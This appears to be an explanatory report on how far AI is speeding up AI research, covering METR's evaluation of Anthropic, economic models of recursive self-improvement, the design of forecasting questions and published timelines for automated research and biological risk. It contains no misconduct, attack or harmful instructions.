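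### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR also considered causes other than AI for the acceleration at Anthropic. It is confident that training compute, the most obvious alternative, was not growing any faster than before. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

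AI-attributable acceleration is the actual pace of progress divided by the pace there would be without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an acceleration of roughly 1.6. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes AI contributed nothing before October 2025, but researchers were already using it to write code by then.

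Staff told METR that most of the speed-up still came from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research at Anthropic could therefore be moving nearly twice as fast as before while still depending on human researchers.

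Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. The estimate of 1.9 is too close to the required doubling to tell from the data whether progress is just above or below it. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

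### What outside evaluators would need to see

Before METR's study, nearly all the evidence came from what companies chose to disclose. Toner and colleagues describe these disclosures as patchy and call for collecting existing indicators more systematically and adding new ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures that companies and outsiders could track over time. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which should rise if companies spend more on computers and less on people as AI takes over the work. It could also rise because chips become more expensive or experiments get larger, so an evaluator would have to read it alongside other records.

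To check the 26%, an evaluator would need a random sample of the work records behind it, including work not discussed on Slack. Human experts could rate the sample without seeing the model's ratings. Rating the February records again with the August model would show whether Claude had taken over more work or the August model gives higher ratings to the same work. For the code share and agent-workdays, an evaluator would want to know how much of the output researchers kept, how long they spent checking it, and whether it changed a later model.

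Checking the acceleration itself requires data that companies guard closely. METR received scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, histories of algorithmic efficiency, agent spending, internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. A company could get stronger evidence about cause by randomly limiting AI use on some comparable projects for a few months, but it would have to accept slower progress on them.

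METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the methods could increase the risk METR was investigating. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't examine, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret that evidence.

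METR depends on companies for access to their models. It accepts no payment for evaluations, but the companies let it use the models for free, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warned the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

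Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If two evaluators analysed the same data separately, the public could learn whether they reached the same estimate, even if the data stayed secret. A government could demand the unredacted evidence, and thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena METR's full report.

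## When automated research would speed itself up

For AI research to be recursively self-improving, each advance in AI has to yield enough extra research to bring the next advance at least as quickly as the last, even though the next one is usually harder to find. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't establish recursive self-improvement, because AI could double the pace of research once and then have no further effect.

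In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this might not happen, even if AI did all the research. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training.

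### The simplest model

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Let R be the total amount of research up to now, and S the level of the software, meaning how efficiently it turns computing power into capability. For example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so S rose 700-fold on that measure. The model assumes that

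S = R^r

Here r is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Better software also makes research faster, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The rate of research is therefore proportional to S:

dR/dt = k × S

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

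| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times |

If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about eight and eleven months. Software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. At r = 1, the doubling time stays at six months indefinitely. At r = 1.5, the next two doublings take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 29 months.

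Nothing real can double infinitely many times. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and treats a model's prediction of it as a sign that the model must stop applying at some earlier point. The model could still be a good guide to the first ten doublings, which would make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more able. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and suggests that the model may give a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

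### Estimates of r

The highest recent estimates of r come from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill. Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, they got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call the uncertainty in r substantial but conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

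The timing depends heavily on the starting pace. In the simple model with r = 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast after ten doublings, which together take about 4.4 times as long as the first. The ten doublings take 16 months if software efficiency starts out growing tenfold a year, and almost three years if it starts out growing threefold a year. Published estimates of recent growth cover the whole range between these two rates.

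Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for r, which is on the boundary. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency was roughly tripling each year, and so were companies' staff and chips, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If efficiency was growing tenfold a year, which is Ho's 2026 estimate for all of software development rather than just the first stage of training, r would be 2.1. If research inputs grew faster than staff and chips did, perhaps because companies were also running more AI agents, r would be lower.

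The estimates of r above 1 are consistent with two earlier studies, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who are also among the 22 authors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies found that software progress does not accelerate without additional feedback. That finding applies to a fixed research workforce. In the simple model, percentage growth in S falls over time if the amount of research each year is constant, whatever the value of r. The acceleration comes entirely from the growing number of AI researchers.

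All these figures describe a period when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show how r would change with millions of AI researchers. The AIs might duplicate each other's work more than a few thousand people do, which would lower r, or they might coordinate better than people can.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

The case for a software-driven explosion begins with the size of the potential workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies employ now. Better software takes effect almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues also argue that if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast,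 progress would probably slow dramatically, so it would be surprising if a vast increase in research labor had no effect.

Erdil, who took part in the 2023 debate about automating remote jobs, doubts that software alone could drive such an acceleration. He argues mainly that research effort and computing power are complements. Researchers need chips to test which ideas work, so if there were a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for computing time. A tenfold cut in staff could therefore slow research greatly even if a tenfold increase would barely speed it up.

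A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose research effort depends on both AI labour and computing power for experiments:

effort = labour^a × experiments^(1−a)

If experiments stay fixed, doubling S doubles labour but raises effort only by a factor of 2^a. Growth then accelerates only if r × a is above 1. If a is one half, r must exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other than in this formula, a falls as labour becomes abundant, and the acceleration eventually stops even if r starts very high.

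Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Past software progress doesn't refute Erdil, because computing power was growing quickly throughout. Any estimate of r that counts only researchers as the input attributes to them progress that extra chips made possible.

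One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from small training runs, the same chips can perform more of these runs as efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and an AI workforce might get much better at this. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

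Another reason for doubt is that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but 1.5 times for small ones. Some new methods may help only when a company also has more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, such methods would soon stop helping. However, companies may have found these methods because they expected more chips and looked for ways to use them. An AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would look for other kinds of methods, and there is little historical evidence about what it would find.

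### Growth spurts

The feedback can begin before AI automates everything, but partial automation can make it stop early. Amdahl's law also applies to the compute used in training, so if AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when the other parts use most of the compute.

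Some kinds of software also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other kinds have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal, so the ceiling for software as a whole is unclear.

METR has tested for this kind of slowdown on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that a further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models an already optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off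 after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. Adding more robots clears those branches sooner but doesn't bring the higher ones within reach. If this is right, running more copies of the same model would do little for research, and most of the gain would have to come from better models. However, the test used a single heavily optimised program, in which improvements are hard to find, and stronger models have come out since.

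Davidson and others have shown in a separate theoretical model that tasks that are hard for AI need not stop an explosion, as long as AI automates both software and hardware research quickly enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will slow the rest.

### The time between generations

In the simple model, every improvement goes straight back into research. In practice, an improvement that requires training a new AI model has to wait for the training run, which can take three months or more.

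Ord shows that this minimum training time prevents progress from reaching infinity in a finite time, as it does in the model when r is above 1, because that would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. With a fixed gap of three months, there can only be four generations a year. Growth could still be fast enough to justify most of the worries people have about an explosion. If four successive generations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as efficient as the ones before them, software would improve 1,024-fold in a year.

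Developers can also shorten the wait by improving a model with more training after its main run, or by training new models more efficiently so they reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### How strong the feedback is now

While people still do part of the research, r alone does not decide the matter. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

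strength = r × e × c

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of points gained for a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strength is above 1.

Since c is about 6.5, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort to maintain the pace, which is about 15% more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to maintain the pace, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

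Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure, while reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

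Their numbers could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole. If human labour accounts for only a third of research inputs, making it four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6, or only 3% a point. But if r is 2.1, as the faster estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls to about 7% a point and 9% would be enough. The gain may also have sped up recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold even at r = 1.

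The conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess about the period up to mid-2026, but it gives little reassurance about late 2026. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and that they were least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. Anthropic's staff have since reported a 12-fold gain, but the figure comes from informal polls and covers a longer stretch of the index. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not reached the threshold by September, and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

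The paper's estimates imply that, with a fixed amount of computing power for running AI researchers, one more ECI point makes their combined labour about 16% to 35% more effective. The effect on total research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. At r = 1, that share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold, or nearly all of the budget if the lower estimate is right. Companies don't publish the share. OpenAI said in July that the part of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could still be a small share if it started as a very small one.

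### Money and narrow skills

AI progress can also speed itself up through the economy. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. AI companies already benefit from this. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to the feedback from software, the combination can be strong enough to sustain an acceleration even when software alone is not. This would be slower than a software-driven explosion because chips and data centres take time to build.

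An acceleration could also be narrow. The software loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become superhuman at tasks with easily checked results, such as coding and mathematics, while improving much more slowly at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that superintelligence in every domain will soon follow automated research, though he calls this almost the default story. He thinks AI can learn to solve the world's problems only by working on them, which takes time. If he is right, AI could cross the threshold for ML research long before it can do most remote work. But a narrow system might also discover a much more efficient way for models to learn, which would help with everything.

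### What crossing the threshold requires

The relevant ML capability is turning better software into enough additional research without more people or chips. Each doubling of software efficiency has to raise total research effort by a factor of at least 2^(1/r), which is a doubling at r = 1 and a 59% increase at r = 1.5. Automating a fixed share of tasks, or having AI write a fixed share of code, doesn't guarantee this. In practice, AI would probably have to do most of the research that people now do, including deciding which experiments get scarce computing power, because any essential part left to people would soon hold back the rest.

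To declare the threshold crossed, evaluators would need better measurements than companies have published:

| Quantity | Evidence so far | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Computing power used to train models since 2024 |
| Growth in research inputs | Staff and chips each growing about threefold a year | Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
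| Extra research effort per gain in capability | Staff surveys, implying about 9% per ECI point | Trials that randomly give teams an older or a newer model |
| Need for experiments | Inconclusive data on prices | Trials that vary teams' staff and computing power |
| Time between generations | Training runs of three months or more | Records of how soon improvements return to research |

Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, Erdil's objection is probably right. Spending figures are harder to get because they are commercially valuable. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them to regulators and outside auditors.

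To show that automated research was speeding itself up, evaluators would have to check that the pace of progress would still be rising without extra staff and chips. Extra staff and chips could produce a faster pace even with a feedback strength well below 1.

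## How the crossing dates are forecast

Forecasting a date for fully automated research requires a precise description of the event and an assumption about how progress will continue, as well as evidence such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. People who choose different descriptions or assumptions can get dates decades apart from the same evidence.

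### Turning a threshold into a question

The prediction that "AI will do most remote work by 2030" is hard to score because people might still disagree in 2030 about whether it came true. Forecasters avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. The criteria should name a judge, set a deadline and cover the case where nobody runs the relevant test.

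Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy, separates questions that suit a public forecasting tournament from similar-looking ones that may be impossible to resolve. For questions without an official source, Sempere suggests a "resolution council", a panel that gives its best estimate.

He defines the automated share of labour as the fraction of all the hours people worked in 2023 that are no longer needed to produce the intended output or a close substitute. By the same standard, technology has automated perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960, because people now type their own emails. Each such figure would take a small research project to work out, so a panel may be necessary.

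A forecast can depend heavily on how the question is resolved if nobody runs the test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to pass a test by the deadline and, independently, a 30% chance that anyone will run it. If a missing test counts as a "no", the correct forecast is 18%, which readers could easily mistake for doubt about AI. If a missing test voids the question, the forecast is 60%. That forecast matches the chance that AI can pass only if the decision to run the test is unrelated to the likely result, and companies may avoid tests they expect to be embarrassing.

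The table gives a possible question for each threshold. The remote-work question relies on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| | Remote work | Bioweapon uplift | ML research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent scores at least 50% on the RLI | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of trained life scientists who complete a harmless project outside their specialty by at least 15 percentage points | An outside evaluator with internal data estimates that AI makes a leading company's progress at least three times as fast as it would be without AI |
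| Judge | Scale Labs | Three biosecurity researchers who can see unpublished results | Five researchers with no financial ties to AI companies |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| If nobody runs the test | Void | Void | The panel gives its own estimate |

The remote-work question looks the clearest, but it is still open to dispute. Scale Labs says the leaderboard uses the 230 private projects, but scores such as 8.33% match a whole number of successes out of 240, not 230. Its page also lists a budget of $30 per project, while the latest results allowed $50 or $150. Small differences like these can decide a question. With a cut-off of 16%, the question would have resolved as "yes" on the 16.1% that The Decoder reported for Claude Fable 5, based on 218 projects, and as "no" on the later 15.8%.

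For the biology question, people could disagree about whether a bacteriologist is outside her specialty when she works with viruses, and whether a gain of 15 percentage points in a small trial is enough. If 40% of the control group finished and 55% of the AI group did, each group would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the question required significance, forecasters would also have to predict whether the organisers could afford a trial that large.

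The ML question depends on evaluators having access to the company. A company whose research was accelerating sharply might stop admitting them, so voiding the question when they lack access would discard the cases that matter most. Using the panel's estimate instead avoids that, but its members may know little about what happens inside the company. They would also need a rule for wide ranges, such as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic. Forecasters should state whether they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

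### Extending the RLI trend

The simplest way to forecast the RLI question is to assume that the best score keeps rising at the same rate. It rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, or 1.66 percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 50% after about 21 more months.

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters often use log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

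p is the share of projects that the agent completes. The log-odds rose from −3.66 (p = 2.5%) to −1.67 (p = 15.8%), or about 0.25 a month. Log-odds are zero at 50% and 4.60 at 99%. A steady rise in log-odds gives an S-shaped curve, with progress that is slow near 0% and 100% and fast in between.

| Method | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 21 months (April 2028) | 50 months (September 2030) |
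| Log-odds | 7 months (February 2027) | 25 months (August 2028) |

The dates are counted from July 2026. The log-odds curve reaches 50% before the draft question's deadline, the end of 2027, and the straight line reaches it afterward, so the curve predicts "yes" and the line predicts "no".

Both curves pass exactly through the two existing scores, so those scores can't show which method is right, but a third could. For November 2026, the straight line predicts about 22% and the log-odds curve about 34%, a gap much larger than the standard error of about 3 points for a score in that range. Models stronger than Fable 5 are now available, but no score above its 15.8% appears to have been published.

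An older score is weak evidence for the S-shaped log-odds curve over the straight line. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about three months after the benchmark, scored 4.2%, while the straight line would have given 7.5% and the log-odds curve about 5%. But the Center for AI Safety introduced larger budgets and the critic agent after that test, and these changes could also have produced a slow start followed by a jump.

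The change of set-up affects the forecast. If the best launch agent would have scored 5% with the 2026 set-up, the log-odds curve would reach 50% after about 11 months and 99% after 39, and the straight line would reach them after 25 and 62 months. Sampling error also affects it. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their 95% intervals, the forecast of seven months to 50% could become as short as three months or as long as 20.

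The figures for 99% are the least reliable, because even a very good freelancer might not score that high. A 99% score also wouldn't mean that AI could do 99% of remote work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the RLI and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a profession end to end.

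### Four years or twenty

Another approach is to extrapolate financial trends. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in April 2025, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. In the 2023 debate, about a year and a half earlier, his median was 40 years for 99% of fully remote jobs.

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the AI industry and publishes its accounts every quarter. He set the threshold at $20 trillion a year, his estimate of worldwide wages for work that can be done remotely. Sales of Nvidia's AI chips were about $100 billion in 2024, so they would have to double between seven and eight times to reach it. At one doubling a year, they would get there in about 2032.

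Erdil expected growth to slow. Worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If one doubling took a year, the next would take 1.4 years and the one after that two years. He rejected a straight-line extrapolation of Nvidia's recent revenue, which would have put the date centuries away.

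Critics replied that AI companies could automate all this work without earning $20 trillion from it, because competition would force them to charge much less than the wages they replaced. If they kept 10% of the value, their revenue would be $2 trillion, 100 times the $20 billion or so they were earning in early 2025. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in just over four years, in 2029. But the main proponent of this calculation thought there was only about a 30% chance that growth would continue at that pace.

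The choice of threshold accounts for most of this disagreement. If the threshold were $2 trillion, Nvidia's revenue would need only 4.3 doublings on Erdil's own figures, instead of 7.6. Nobody knows what share of the value AI companies will keep, and that share could differ greatly between a market with one leading model and one with ten similar models. Both calculations start from early 2025 and need to be redone with current revenue.

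Revenue is an imperfect guide to ability. AI might be able to do a job for years before employers reorganise their work around it, so revenue could reach $2 trillion long after AI was capable of the work. It could also do so sooner, if people bought enough AI that helped workers without replacing them.

Erdil also argues from computing power. He expects AI to need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces, since AI's advantage in speed and cost has been shrinking as it takes on harder tasks. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power he estimates for all human brains combined. This supports a date around 2045 only if AI uses computing power about as efficiently as a brain does, and he says it is unclear whether AI will be more or less efficient.

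### How wording moves a date

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. Respondents may have pictured routine tasks for the first question and surgeons or judges for the second.

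In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts, got a median expert date of 2050 for AGI. Its demanding definition required AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date was conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A forecaster with both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

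In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which has nothing to do with remote work. Neither date is a direct forecast of when AI could do half, or 99%, of remote jobs.

### Forecasts of biological risk

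Biology has fewer published crossing dates. Forecasters have more often estimated how much a given AI capability would raise the risk. In the largest study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

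The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the annual risk stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level on the VCT, a test in their own field, until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

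The experts who gave the 1.5% figure were estimating the annual risk in a world where AI had passed the test, and they may have imagined that such a model would also be much better at guiding people through practical work. o3's pass therefore does not show that the risk has been 1.5% a year since. When the institute surveyed 77 other experts and forecasters after o3 had passed, their median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but the second group evidently did not think the VCT result had increased the risk fivefold.

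Forecasters in the later survey also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most expected AI to help much more than it did.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
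| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had therefore expected AI to do well on a written test later than it did, and had overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the laboratory result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner. But only 17 took part, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

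After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These numbers may be too low, because people just surprised by a poor result can rely on it too heavily, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held trial participants back in 2025. The forecasts also cover only novices, so they don't include a date for the PhD student with a laboratory.

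Parry and colleagues also asked about a stronger result, in which 25% of people with AI finished and 5% of those without it. That result would raise the median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attack also requires motive, materials and a way to release the pathogen. The estimates also include accidental leaks, which AI advice to attackers would not affect.

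Safeguards can change these forecasts as much as AI can. In the earlier study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With protections against model misuse and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

### Dates for automated research

Forecasters have published many dates for the automation of ML research, but they use different milestones. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy, when it could make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She allowed about two more years for parity, when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and at most another year for supremacy. Counted from 2026, that puts parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031.

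The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI reaches when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had reduced his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

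Such forecasts are sensitive to the assumed doubling rate and the required horizon, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If the current 80% horizon were two hours, reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) would take 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the slower rate. The faster rate would cut this to 46 months, and combining it with the lower requirement would cut it to 40. The actual model is more complicated because it also lets AI speed up its own progress.

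By August, the group saw "huge weaknesses" in this method, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They track uplift minus one, because a factor of one means no help. For example, if AI doubles engineers' speed and an Automated Coder would have to make them nine times as fast, the quantity has to grow from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the milestone is 18 months away. Forecasters still have to guess the uplift required, and engineers are poor judges of the current uplift.

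METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Despite its name, it does not require AI to be better than people working with AI. It is therefore close to Cotra's parity, though harder to reach because she compares AI with a company's actual staff. Much of the difference between her date of about 2030 and their 2027 must come from the forecasts themselves, partly because Cotra wrote before METR's report. Since then, according to Mother Jones' *The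 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, before METR's report | Parity in AI research | Around 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
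| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |

OpenAI's date is a target, not a 50% forecast. A company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or impress investors, and OpenAI will also decide what counts as an automated researcher. Clark gave probabilities, but he helps run a company that is trying to build such systems, which gives him better information than most forecasters and may also bias him.

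Other well-informed people expect a longer wait. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit less than a 30% chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. That is about half of Clark's figure for the same date, even though Clark's milestone seems at least as demanding. *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says some people are overreacting to METR's report.

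### How well the forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, offers a partial check. Published in April 2025, it describes how AI might automate coding and then all AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But after METR's report, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

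Both results can be correct, because the grading covered a range of quantities, while the newer claim concerns only AI-attributable acceleration at Anthropic. The group estimated this acceleration at 1.7-fold, but it would be only about 1.2-fold if Anthropic's true pace were at the low end of METR's range. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one uncertain estimate could easily move back.

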